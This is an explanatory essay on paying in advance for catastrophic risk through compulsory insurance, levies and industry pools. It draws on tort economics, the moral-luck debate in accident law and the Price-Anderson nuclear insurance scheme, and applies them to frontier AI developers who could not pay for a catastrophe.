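# Paying in advance for catastrophic risk: compulsory insurance, levies and pooled funds

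## Why lawsuits fail when the harm is too large

Some industries run a small risk of causing more damage than any company in them could pay for. A nuclear reactor can melt down, a loaded oil tanker can break up off a coast, and a bank can fail and drag other banks down with it. Many researchers now add the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models to the list, because an attacker might use one to design a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or the developers might lose control of one. Ordinarily the victim of an accident sues whoever caused it and recovers the loss, but a lawsuit can't recover more than the company is able to pay. For very large risks, governments and industries have therefore set up arrangements that divide the cost among the possible payers before anything goes wrong.

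Economists and lawyers call a payment *ex post* if it is owed after the harm, as with a court's award of damages, and *ex ante* if it is owed before. A firm owes an ex ante charge whether or not any harm ever occurs. The case for ex ante charges rests on the situations in which ex post liability fails, and these are easier to understand after seeing how liability is supposed to work.

### How liability works when the defendant can pay

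A damages award moves a loss from the victim to the injurer, so the courts act as a kind of insurer for people who suffer accidents. The prospect of paying damages also gives potential injurers a reason to be careful. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of the economic theory behind this second effect, and his *Liability for Accidents* (2005) surveys it under two rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was, while under the negligence rule he pays only if he took less care than the court's standard. Courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as work with explosives.

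Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the size of the harm. Society does best when *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A strictly liable injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so he chooses the level of care that is best for society. The negligence rule leads him to the same level if the court sets the standard correctly, because meeting it then costs him less than falling short and paying for accidents.

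Negligence and strict liability also lead to different levels of activity. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he drives more miles or runs more plants than he would if he had to pay for them. Strict liability corrects this as well, because he expects to pay for the harm that remains even when he is careful.

Suppose a line of business has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million a year. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $250 million a year. A strictly liable firm with more than $500 billion in net assets would buy the precaution without a regulator's prompting, because it would keep the whole saving.

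### The defendant who cannot pay

If a firm with $50 billion in assets poses the same risk, a court can order it to pay $500 billion, but the firm can pay only what it has. Its expected payment is therefore $50 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. The precaution would cut that payment to $25 million. Even a firm that is neither reckless nor mistaken about the odds would decline to spend $100 million to save $25 million, so society forgoes a net gain of $150 million a year.

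This is the judgment-proof problem. Lawyers sometimes use "judgment-proof" only for people with no assets at all, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses it for anyone who could not pay in full the damages a court might order. In his simplest example, an injurer with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 exactly as he would treat one that costs them $30,000. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

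The utility may spend too little on safety once it has the plant, and it may build the plant when it should not. The same is true of the $50 billion firm. With the precaution, its business costs society $350 million a year ($100 million for the precaution and $250 million in remaining expected harm). Without it, the business costs the firm only $50 million a year in expected payments. If the business earns between $50 million and $350 million a year, the firm will keep running it even though society would be better off if it stopped.

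Shavell also found that under strict liability, injurers with very low assets take no care, and care then rises steadily with assets. Under negligence, an injurer ignores the standard below some level of assets and meets it in full above that level, even if his assets are still smaller than the harm he might cause. Care responds differently under the two rules because meeting the negligence standard frees him from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability the same spending only makes liability less likely. The table applies this to the example, assuming that a court would treat the precaution as the required standard and that the firm cares only about its average costs.

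| Firm's assets | Expected payment a year without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution under strict liability | Buys it under strict liability? | Buys it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $125 million | No | No |
| $150 billion | $150 million | $175 million | No | Yes |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $350 million | Yes | Yes |

The firm needs more than $200 billion in assets before strict liability gives it enough reason to take the precaution. Under a negligence rule, it needs more than $100 billion. The negligence rule therefore reduces the problem, but the firm then ignores the remaining $250 million of expected harm when deciding whether to be in the business.

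Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance that would cover the shortfall. A fair premium for full cover would be $500 million a year, and $450 million of that would pay for losses the firm would never bear if it were uninsured. Shavell shows that an injurer in this position who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and that one who dislikes risk buys it only once his assets pass a certain level. The parties whose accidents would leave the most unpaid are therefore the least likely to insure voluntarily.

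Forcing judgment-proof firms to insure secures money for victims. Under strict liability it also corrects their decision about whether to be in the business, because the premium charges them for the harm they can expect to cause. Whether it makes them more careful depends on whether the insurer can see what they do. If it can, it charges careless firms more, and in Shavell's model they then take the right amount of care. If it cannot, full cover removes their financial reason to take care, because the insurer pays for any accident and the premium does not fall when they are more careful. For example, a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy may skimp on inspections or operator training, whereas without the policy its own $200 million would have been at stake. Economists call this tendency to take less care when others bear part of the loss moral hazard. Friedman (2025),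 in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, an article on making AI companies answer for one another's catastrophes, points out that a judgment-proof firm is already in this position, because the public covers any loss above the firm's assets without having agreed to and without collecting a premium.

A catastrophe can cost far more than even a large company could pay. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. A company with $50 billion could pay for two-fifths of the hurricane damage and about 0.3 per cent of the pandemic's cost. A nuclear accident can also cost more than the plant's operator can pay. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese state had to put up money so that the plant's owner could compensate the victims.

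Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are large, but Friedman doubts that any one of them could cover losses on this scale. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a paper on what AI law can borrow from nuclear power, makes the milder claim that they are judgment-proof "to an extent". That wording seems right, since the shortfall grows with the size of the harm. A high share price would not help much, because it reflects expected future profits, and a company would lose most of those after causing a catastrophe.

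Competition makes matters worse in AI. Friedman argues that a developer that moves staff and computing power from new capabilities to safety risks losing ground to rivals that do not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would rather slow down. Such a firm needs a stronger incentive than usual to take care, but the judgment-proof problem weakens the incentive that liability provides.

### When nobody can trace the cause

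Even a rich defendant may escape liability if the victims cannot prove that it caused their harm. Courts will not hold a party liable for a loss it did not cause. In Shavell's example, a firm that discharges a carcinogen into a stream owes nothing to a neighbour whose cancer turns out to have another cause. To decide what a party caused, courts compare what happened with what would have happened had it acted differently, and attribute only the difference to that party.

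The test can be hard to apply to pollution. The substance spreads widely, each victim may suffer only a little, and illness can appear years after the discharge. Where there is proof, it is often statistical. More people near a polluted stream may have fallen ill than chance would explain, but nobody can say which of them the polluter harmed. Many of these victims never sue.

AI products create similar trouble because several companies may be involved in making one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of AI harms that cross borders, describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but it is unsettled whether the American developer shares the liability. The patient would have to argue the point across two legal systems,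 about software that is opaque even to specialists.

A catastrophe could make causation even harder to establish. Suppose terrorists design a pathogen with help from two companies' models, either of which would have been enough. Removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, so if causation depends only on whether the harm would have happened without a given model, neither developer caused it. Courts have special doctrines for some cases like this, but a developer deciding today how much to spend on safety cannot be sure that those doctrines would make it liable.

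If a court had only a one in five chance of tying the loss to the $50 billion firm, the firm's expected payment would drop from $50 million a year to $10 million. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize scholars for treating defendants who escape liability and defendants who cannot pay as one problem, under interchangeable names. The distinction matters because, when injurers can pay but are held liable only one time in five, a court can restore their incentive to take care by multiplying damages by five. Higher damages have no effect on a firm that a single award would already bankrupt. The $50 billion firm would lose $50 billion whether the judgment were for $500 billion or $2.5 trillion.

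Lawmakers can instead make causation easier to prove. Tran describes reforms and proposals that presume an AI system to be defective unless its developer shows otherwise. This helps claimants who have a sound case but cannot get the evidence. If such rules go too far, though, firms may have to pay for harm they did not cause, and Shavell notes that this may lead them to take excessive precautions or abandon worthwhile activities.

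### When no court or claimant remains

A lawsuit also needs a working court and somebody to bring the claim. Trout observes that courts act only after harm has occurred and depend on costly litigation, case by case. After a car crash, this process is merely slow. After the worst events, there may be no trial at all, because the disaster has overwhelmed the courts, killed the people who would have sued, or both.

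A single country's courts may be unable to deal with harm that crosses borders. Tran defines catastrophic cross-border harms as those that would exceed any single state's capacity to regulate or remedy them. Victims in several countries would face disputes over which court has jurisdiction and whose law applies. Standards of compensation would vary widely between countries, and some courts would have little capacity to take on a foreign technology company. Victims who won would still have to collect the judgment abroad.

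All three failures get worse as the harm grows, because a bigger catastrophe exceeds the defendant's assets by more, tends to involve more contributors, and is more likely to damage the legal system. The $50 billion firm already ignores harm above the value of its assets when it plans. Once there is a chance that no claim will ever reach a court, it also discounts harm below that value.

### Lawsuits, safety rules and payment in advance

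The standard alternative to liability is for the government to write safety rules and enforce them before an accident. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four grounds: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. It concludes that society's existing choices are broadly sensible. Lawsuits deal with everyday accidents, while direct rules provide much of the control over serious hazards to health and the environment.

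For advanced AI, firms' limited assets and the difficulty of bringing a successful suit favour safety rules over liability. But the leading developers understand their systems better than any official does, and a rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect, which favours liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither tool is generally superior and that using both is usually better, because regulators lack information and some liability claims are never brought or go unpaid.

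Safety rules also leave firms with too much reason to be in a risky business, because a firm that obeys them pays nothing for the risk that remains. Shavell explains that if the government required every firm to hold enough assets to cover the worst case, it would shut out some firms that ought to operate. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are about $100,000, because accidents are rare. An operator who can afford the $100,000 ought to be allowed to run it, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some such operators. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) repeats the warning.

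The chemical plant example also suggests an alternative, which is to charge for the risk in advance. The $50 billion firm could never pay $500 billion after a catastrophe, but it could pay the expected harm of $500 million every year, which is one per cent of its assets. If that charge were compulsory and fell to $250 million once the firm took the precaution, the firm would take it. Collecting the charge would need no trial, and it would happen before a catastrophe that might leave nobody to collect it. Trout adds that the companies that get furthest ahead in AI are likely to be the ones that most underestimate its dangers, and that a premium due this year is harder to ignore than a lawsuit that may never come.

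Governments and scholars have devised several ways to collect money on this principle. Compulsory insurance bars a firm from operating unless it is insured for harm to others. For AI, that insurance would have to go far beyond the policies for chatbot errors that insurers are now piloting. In an industry pool, members pledge money in advance but pay only if one of them has a large accident. Under a levy, a public or industry body collects money before any accident and keeps it in a fund for future victims. Under a risk charge, a firm pays an amount based on the expected harm simply for imposing the risk.

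## Whether a party can owe for a risk before any harm

A driver who runs a red light owes a fine even if the crossing was empty, because he broke a rule. A charge for catastrophic risk is harder to justify, because companies would owe it even if they had broken no rule and hurt nobody. Whoever designs such a charge assumes that putting others in danger is enough to make a person or company owe money. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about that assumption for decades, often using careless drivers as their example.

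### Two careless drivers and one accident

Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, imagines two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who are passing through a shopping district at about the speed limit. Both turn their heads for a moment to look at a shoe sale. Fortune looks back at the road and finishes his journey. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, which is modest for such an injury but would bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

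The two men did the same thing, and the outcomes differed only because of the traffic, which neither controlled. Most drivers, like Fortune, make mistakes most days without causing harm. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006), which builds on Waldron's story, cites a 1970 US government study of "good" drivers in Washington, meaning those without an accident in the previous five years. On average they made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. If people should answer only for what they control, it is hard to see why Fate should owe $5 million and Fortune nothing.

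The law could treat them alike by charging neither, but that would leave the whole loss with Hurt, who did nothing wrong. It could also charge both. Suppose 1,000 drivers glance away like this, and each glance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury. On average, one of them will hit somebody. If they share that loss equally, each pays $5,000, Hurt receives the full $5 million, and nobody goes bankrupt.

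The $5,000 is also the expected harm of a single glance, but sharing a loss afterwards differs from paying for the risk in advance. If the 1,000 risks are independent, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of the drivers injures anyone and about a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Drivers who share losses afterwards would owe nothing if none of them injured anyone, and $10,000 each if two of them did. Yet a group that happens to hit nobody has been no more careful than a group that hits two people, so anyone who thinks that luck should not decide what Fate owes ought to think the same about the group. That reasoning supports charging $5,000 for every glance, whether or not an accident follows, instead of sharing losses afterwards.

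Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, defends liability for the risk itself. Corrective justice is the principle that whoever wrongs another must repair the loss, and most of its defenders tie that duty to harm the wrongdoer caused. According to Keating, Schroeder thinks corrective justice is better without the requirement that a particular act caused a particular injury. The argument is that people can only make harm more or less likely when they act, so they should answer for the risk they create.

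Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, reach a more moderate conclusion by comparing three drivers. David, who is usually careful, speeds to work one day and blinds a woman named Amy. Ed speeds and runs stop signs every day but never crashes, partly because other drivers keep out of his way. Fran always drives carefully. David owes enormous damages. Ed, the more dangerous driver, owes at most a fine and otherwise gets the same treatment as Fran. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that any fair accident law must include some liability for creating risk, though it need not be as heavy as liability for causing harm. Their premise is that justice should keep undeserved luck from deciding such outcomes. They admit that they do not defend it and that some readers will not share it.

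A charge for risk would not remove every kind of luck. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007), point out that drivers are also lucky or unlucky in how skilled they are and in how fragile the person they hit is. A charge based on expected harm averages over everyone a driver might hit, so it would not depend on how fragile the actual victim is. But a clumsy driver would still pay more than a skilled one who tried just as hard, because the charge depends on danger, which is only loosely related to blame.

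### Equal odds as equal treatment

A defender of the present rule can reply that Fate and Fortune were already treated equally, because each ran the same chance of owing $5 million. Lewis examines a defence of this kind for criminal law in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, meaning to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses, so the state executes Dee for murder and gives Dum a short prison sentence. The two are equally wicked and dangerous, and society has the same reason to deter both. Lewis rejects all the usual explanations for the difference in punishment. One is that success shows a more determined attempt. He answers that success is poor evidence of determination, and that a court could look at better evidence.

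Lewis's own explanation begins with an imagined penalty, under which everyone convicted of attempted murder faces the same risk of death that he imposed on his victim. A man who gave his victim an 80 per cent chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and is executed if he draws a short one. Lewis then changes the procedure in steps. First the draw takes place before the trial, then a re-enactment of the shooting replaces the straws, and finally the original shooting serves as its own re-enactment. The criminal now dies if his victim died and otherwise serves a short sentence, which is what already happens. Lewis concludes that the present law is a disguised lottery, and exactly as just as an open one would be.

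Lewis cannot decide whether an open lottery would be just. He imagines an argument in which one speaker says people already accept lotteries as a fair way to assign a burden that cannot be divided. The other replies that two equally guilty men deserve to suffer equally, yet one is dead and the other is free. Lewis thinks the lottery's defender is winning the argument but that justice is somehow on the other side. He concludes of the present practice, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

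Waldron considers whether the same defence could work for accidents. Fate and Fortune would each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 million bill. The expected cost is $5,000, the amount the pool would charge each of them. If a lottery with equal odds counts as equal treatment, Fate has much less to complain about.

The defence is weaker in accident law than in Lewis's example, where every criminal who draws a short straw has a life to lose. Fate cannot pay all he owes, and Hurt bears the rest. A poor driver therefore has less to lose than a rich one who takes the same risk. The unpaid loss matters more here because, as Waldron notes, compensating victims is central to accident law and at best incidental to criminal law. So even someone who thinks the lottery is fair between the drivers has a reason to prefer a pool when the losses could exceed what any one of them owns, as they would for the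 $50 billion firm.

In practice, car insurance has removed most of the luck from what careless drivers pay. Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, argues that lucky careless drivers already pay for the injuries caused by unlucky ones, because nearly everyone pays premiums into the same fund. American accident lawyers report that individual defendants almost never pay any of their own money. Baker adds that insurance would remove luck completely only if cover were as large as the liability and premiums depended on how people drive rather than on their accident record. Neither condition fully holds even for cars. A typical American state requires cover of only $25,000 per injured person, which would pay half of one per cent of Hurt's claim.

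### A debt to a particular victim

Many defenders of corrective justice reject the starting point of the luck argument. Ernest Weinrib, whom Keating treats as the leading figure among them, holds that a debt in private law connects the person who did a harm with the person who suffered it. On his view, if courts stop requiring that connection, private law disappears as a distinct way of settling disputes. So Fate owes Hurt because he broke Hurt's back, but Fortune owes Hurt nothing, however careless he was, because he did nothing to him.

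Weinrib can explain why Hurt's compensation should come from Fate, which his opponents struggle to do, because on his view Fate owes it for having injured Hurt. It is less clear whom Fortune would be paying. Suppose Fortune's glance endangered 500 people on the street and he pays them his $5,000. Each gets $10, and if another driver cripples one of them the next day, that person has $10 towards a $5 million loss. To help the injured, the money would have to go into a common fund, and it would then look more like a tax than a debt to anyone.

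Arthur Ripstein objects that Waldron and Schroeder want to remove the effects of chance but compensate only people injured by someone's carelessness. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann compare Amy, who loses her sight in a car accident at twenty, with Carol, who goes blind from meningitis at the same age. If luck makes outcomes unfair, Carol has as good a claim to compensation as Amy. Ripstein thinks a consistent theory must either compensate everyone through general social insurance or accept that the cause of an injury matters. If the cause matters, he sees no reason to ignore which driver caused the injury.

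Keating answers that people have reason to resent what others do to them, but no reason to resent nature, so a fund for victims of human carelessness can consistently exclude meningitis. This seems right, and a fund for oil spills can exclude hurricanes for the same reason. In reply to Weinrib, he compares imposing a risk to buying a lottery ticket. Buying a ticket and winning are separate events, and the first usually happens without the second. The same is true of glancing away while driving and crippling a motorcyclist.

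He adds that modern accidents come mainly from large organized activities. If a company fills enough pressurized bottles, some will burst. Which bottle bursts and which worker filled it are matters of luck, but injuries are a predictable result of the activity. The activity as a whole has more to do with the injury than any one person's act, so everyone who takes part in it and profits from it should share the cost.

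That argument applies better to bursting bottles, which break at a steady rate, than to a catastrophe that may happen once or never. Keating himself prefers the negligence rule for isolated accidents, because nobody can spread their cost and strict liability would only move a crushing loss from one unlucky person to another. Paying in advance makes the cost more regular, though, because a company can treat a yearly charge as an ordinary business expense even when the accident itself is unpredictable.

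Jules Coleman, another theorist of corrective justice, gives more room to pools. Perry, in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, describes Coleman's "annulment" theory, whose basic principle is that wrongful gains and losses should be wiped out. On this theory Hurt should get his money, but it need not come from Fate or through a lawsuit. A pool is then fair if it makes good the losses that carelessness causes and takes back whatever the careless gained by it. Fortune gained only a look at some shoes, but a company that skips six months of safety testing gains six months on its rivals, and the same principle seems to support charging it for that gain even if no accident follows.

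*Risks, Wrongs, and Responsibility*, a review of Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), notes that he was still defending annulment the year the book appeared. In the book, however, he adds a principle that places the duty to repair a loss on the person responsible for it. Under this principle, a pool is easier to defend when its members had some part in the loss than when, like Fortune, they merely ran similar risks.

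### Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm

Opponents of advance charges ask who has been harmed. If exposure to a risk is itself a harm, anyone put at risk has already been harmed. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping housemate and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and she never finds out.

Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), holds that exposure to risk is itself a harm. She doubts that the law should treat two risk-takers alike merely because they are equally to blame, since blame matters less to legal responsibility than to moral judgement. Her case for legal liability therefore has to rest on what the risk does to the person exposed to it. Perry, in a chapter on risks and rights, disagrees and holds that a risk of physical harm is not itself a harm. On that view, someone who sleeps through a danger that comes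 to nothing has not been harmed.

Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, says the dominant view is that risk is not harm, but argues that an unwanted risk can harm a person. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harmful. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that a risk in itself makes someone's life go worse, by frustrating a preference or limiting her autonomy, from the claim that it does so through its effects, such as distress. The sleeping housemate felt no distress, and much of the public would feel none about a dangerous AI model, because few people would know that a company was running the risk.

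A person may also wrong somebody without harming her. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk is, other things being equal, wrong. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of his article, explains that such an argument must succeed without appealing to any later injury or to the victim's fear. If Oberdiek is right, the housemate has a complaint against the man with the revolver even though she lost nothing. It is difficult, however, to derive a sum of money from a complaint without a loss.

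In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's suggestion that existing practices of liability and compensation already reflect a basic norm that people are liable for imposing risks. They defend it against Perry and Ripstein's argument that ideas like it are incompatible with central features of negligence law. If they are right, an advance charge would collect from everyone who imposes a risk a debt that courts now collect only from those whose risks lead to harm.

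How much this dispute matters depends on who receives the money. Exposed people must have suffered something to receive it as damages, but they need not have suffered anything if it goes to the state or to a fund for future victims. A government that sells permits for factory discharges, for example, must explain why the factory should pay for the danger, but it does not have to show that each discharge made somebody ill. Weinrib can accept this, since his theory is about what one private party can claim from another.

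Perry also argues that, at least for moral purposes, ordinary facts and scientific knowledge do not settle how large a risk is, which is a problem even for a charge paid to the state. If a 1 in 1,000 chance means that one of every 1,000 similar cases ends in harm, the figure depends on which cases count as similar, for example all careless drivers or only those passing shops on a Saturday. Car insurers have millions of past accidents to compare. For a new kind of AI model there is no obvious comparison, so whoever chooses one has a large say in what the company owes.

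### Why a careful member should pay for a careless one

Fate and Fortune were equally careless, but companies in one industry usually are not. Suppose an industry has ten firms like the $50 billion firm, and all but one buy the precaution. The expected harm is then $250 million a year for each careful firm and $500 million for the careless one, or $2.75 billion in all. If the ten share it equally, each pays $275 million, which is $25 million more than a careful firm's expected harm and $225 million less than the careless firm's.

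A careful firm might object even to the $250 million, since it has done what a court would ask of it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has called strict liability an irrational moral position. Keating replies that paying for harm does not imply that one was wrong to risk it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm and damaged the dock. They were right to stay, but the ship's owner still had to pay. Keating argues that people who profit from a danger should bear its cost, and that the victims of an industrial accident are often strangers who gained little or nothing from the industry. He allows that ordinary drivers endanger one another about equally, so the burden roughly evens out among them. But an AI company puts the public at risk and faces no such risk in return, so on this reasoning the careful firm owes the $250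 million.

The benefit argument is a weaker justification for the extra $25 million. A careful firm gains nothing from a rival's shortcuts and may lose customers because of them. Keating defends shared payment for negligent accidents among drivers who are *similarly* negligent, as Fate and Fortune are, and a careful firm could say that it is more like Fran. But he notes that lawmakers decide by political judgement how broadly to define the enterprise that pays, and that for nuclear power they have included the whole industry. The Price-Anderson pool, for example, bills every American reactor operator for one operator's accident. The benefit argument would also extend beyond the industry. Keating remarks that people in Manhattan who rarely drive still gain something from the tanker trucks that supply petrol. By the same logic, a company's customers should pay part of the charge, which they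 would do if the company raised its prices.

It might be fair to make the nine careful firms each pay the extra $25 million if they could have stopped the careless one. This answer comes closest to meeting Coleman's demand that the people who pay should be responsible for the loss. Equal sharing also gives the nine a reason to get the tenth firm to take the precaution. If it did, each firm's payment would fall to $250 million, and the nine would save $225 million a year between them. They would come out ahead even if they paid the whole $100 million for it. The tenth firm would not buy the precaution alone, because its own payment would fall by only $25 million.

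The argument works only if the nine can see what the tenth is doing and can make it change. Companies guard their research from one another, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree to do together. A firm that can't inspect its competitors isn't responsible for their carelessness in any ordinary sense, and charging it doesn't make it responsible. A government that wants to rely on this justification would have to give members of the pool the right to inspect one another and a way to penalize or expel a member that refuses to improve.

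Firms might also owe the extra money because they agreed to it, for instance by accepting a licence that requires them to join the pool. One of the speakers in Lewis's imaginary argument makes a similar point about criminals, who know about the lottery when they choose to commit the crime. His opponent drops the point and begins the argument again, which is probably fair, because accepting a rule does not make it just. Keating gives the example of a dock owner who, during a gale, could demand almost the full value of a ship for letting it tie up. The shipowner would be sensible to agree, but the demand would still be unreasonable. A government that controls the only licence is in the dock owner's position. Firms that were already in the business when the rule came in had even less choice.

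Consent matters more from the side of the public, who never agreed to the danger. Keating describes liability as the just price of the freedom to put others at risk without asking them. A company that applies for a licence to do something dangerous is asking for that freedom, and the state can reasonably attach a price to it on behalf of those who were not asked. A company that dislikes the price can go into another business, while the people it endangers usually have no similar way to avoid the risk. However, a firm may come to treat the payment as permission to endanger people.

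A licence condition can explain why the state may charge at all, and benefit can explain the $250 million, but the extra $25 million is fair only if the members can actually police one another. Charging the careful firms $250 million each and the careless one $500 million would remove the extra $25 million and raise the same total. The charge would also follow behaviour, as Baker says a fair insurance premium should. In practice, the firms and their regulator may disagree about who is careful, or may not find out until after the accident.

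When a careless firm goes bankrupt, someone else has to bear the costs it cannot pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* frames the question as whether the costs of misfortune should fall on the victims, the whole community, those responsible or somebody else. The victims had no control over the danger, and many of them gained nothing from it. Taxpayers may have gained a little. The careful firms made money in the same dangerous business and may have had some chance to restrain the one that failed. Paying is a hardship for them, but they have less reason to object than anyone else who might be asked to pay.

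## Requiring each party to carry insurance

If the law makes every company insure against the harm it might cause, each pays a premium for its own risk, so careful firms have less reason to complain about paying for careless ones. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry this kind of insurance. To extend the rule to an industry that could cause a catastrophe, lawmakers must decide who has to insure, for how much, and what counts as proof. They then depend on insurers to set the price, inspect the firm and sometimes refuse it cover. American nuclear power has worked this way for more than sixty years.

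### How the nuclear mandate works

In the early years of nuclear power, electricity companies largely refused to build plants because they could not find affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators of commercial power reactors to carry liability insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report for the federal agency that licenses the plants, describes this insurance in detail. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the association that sells the insurance, supplied much of that description.

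The operator buys the policy, but it covers anyone who may have contributed to an accident, including contractors and parts makers, except the federal government. Victims can claim on one policy, and suppliers do not use up scarce insurance by each buying their own. After a severe accident, the operator and its insurers give up most of their legal defences, so a victim has to show only that radioactive material from the plant caused the injury.

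The Act sets the amount at the most that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, regardless of how much damage a meltdown could do. In 1957 insurers offered $60 million, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. The amount has been $450 million a site since 2017, which is less than the first policies offered after adjusting for inflation. It must cover all claims over the life of the policy as well as the insurers' legal costs, although ANI can restore the limit after paying a claim. Operators would pay for a secondary layer of about $12.9 billion above the $450 million, but only after an accident.

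A nuclear plant operator shows the regulator its policy from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) as proof of insurance. The policy has no expiry date and continues while the plant is being dismantled. ANI is a pool, formed because no insurer wanted to carry the risk alone. Each member agrees to pay a fixed share of any loss and is not liable for the share of a member that defaults. In 2019 ANI had 23 member companies, which kept 66 per cent of the risk and passed the rest to other insurers, chiefly a mutual company that the nuclear operators own.

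There have been too few accidents for ANI to calculate premiums from them, so its underwriters use judgement. They charge more for a large reactor than a small one, and more near a city than in open country. These two factors usually affect the price most, and the operator chose both when it built the plant. The underwriters also add a charge or a credit based on how the reactor's operating record compares with those of other reactors. In 2019 the average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the cover.

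ANI influences operators through more than the premium. According to Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it keeps nuclear engineers on staff, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the results. An insurer can also make cover conditional on repairs or refuse it. Because ANI has a monopoly on this cover, an operator that dislikes the inspectors' demands cannot switch to a more lenient insurer.

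A refund plan makes up for some of the guesswork in the premiums. ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve that can pay only for claims and their costs. Ten years later it refunds part of that money, in an amount that depends on the whole industry's claims. In July 2018 policyholders got back just over $53 million, or about 92 per cent of what they had paid into the reserve in 2008. Refunds on premiums from 1957 to 2008 came to more than $782 million, about 62 per cent of the reserve for those years, but the share for 1989 premiums was only 21.5 per cent. The insurers keep the investment income, which makes up around half of their earnings from the business.

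The plan keeps money ready for claims without making operators overpay for decades if insurers overestimate those claims. But it does little to reward an individual operator for taking care. If one operator's mistake led to $10 million in claims and the 58 sites insured in 2019 shared the cost equally, that operator's refund ten years later would be about $170,000 smaller. Each of the other 57 would lose the same amount, which gives operators some reason to watch one another.

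### What a mandate changes for a firm that cannot pay

Without insurance, the $100 million precaution that would halve the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe saves the $50 billion firm only $25 million a year in expected losses. If the law requires the firm to buy cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims, each $1 billion of cover adds $1 million to the yearly premium. The firm can still lose up to its own $50 billion if losses exceed the cover.

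| Cover the law requires | Yearly premium without the precaution | Firm's yearly saving from the precaution if the premium follows risk | Saving if the premium is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $25 million | $25 million |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $26 million | $25 million |
| $150 billion | $150 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| $450 billion | $450 million | $250 million | $25 million |

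The firm will take the precaution only if the law requires more than $150 billion of cover and the insurer charges less to firms that take it. With a flat premium, no amount of cover makes the firm more careful. A flat premium does affect whether the firm stays in business, but it can drive out firms that ought to stay. With $450 billion of cover at a flat premium, the firm's expected costs are $500 million a year, so it would close if it earned $400 million. If it took the precaution, its business would cost society only $350 million a year and would be worth keeping.

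Nobody sells $150 billion of liability cover to one company. Trout proposes that the law require about $2 billion or more from frontier developers, and at that level the discount in the example is only $1 million. A real discount could be larger, partly because a real policy would also pay for smaller, more likely accidents. Insurers also charge far more than the expected cost for a risk they do not understand. Insurers suggested to Trout that a few companies might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. At those rates, the premium for $2 billion of cover, if somebody sold it, would be $120 million to $200 million. Halving the premium would save the firm $60 million to $100 million on top of the $25 million, and the total might be enough to pay for the precaution.

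An insurer would probably not give so large a discount, because it would have to be confident that the precaution worked. For policies of a size that insurers might sell, the conditions are likely to matter at least as much as the price.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurers have sometimes done a regulator's job. American car insurers paid for crash tests long before the government ran its own, and they later lobbied for compulsory airbags. But insurance can also make people careless. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's study of traffic deaths found strong evidence that car insurance does this. Insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits.

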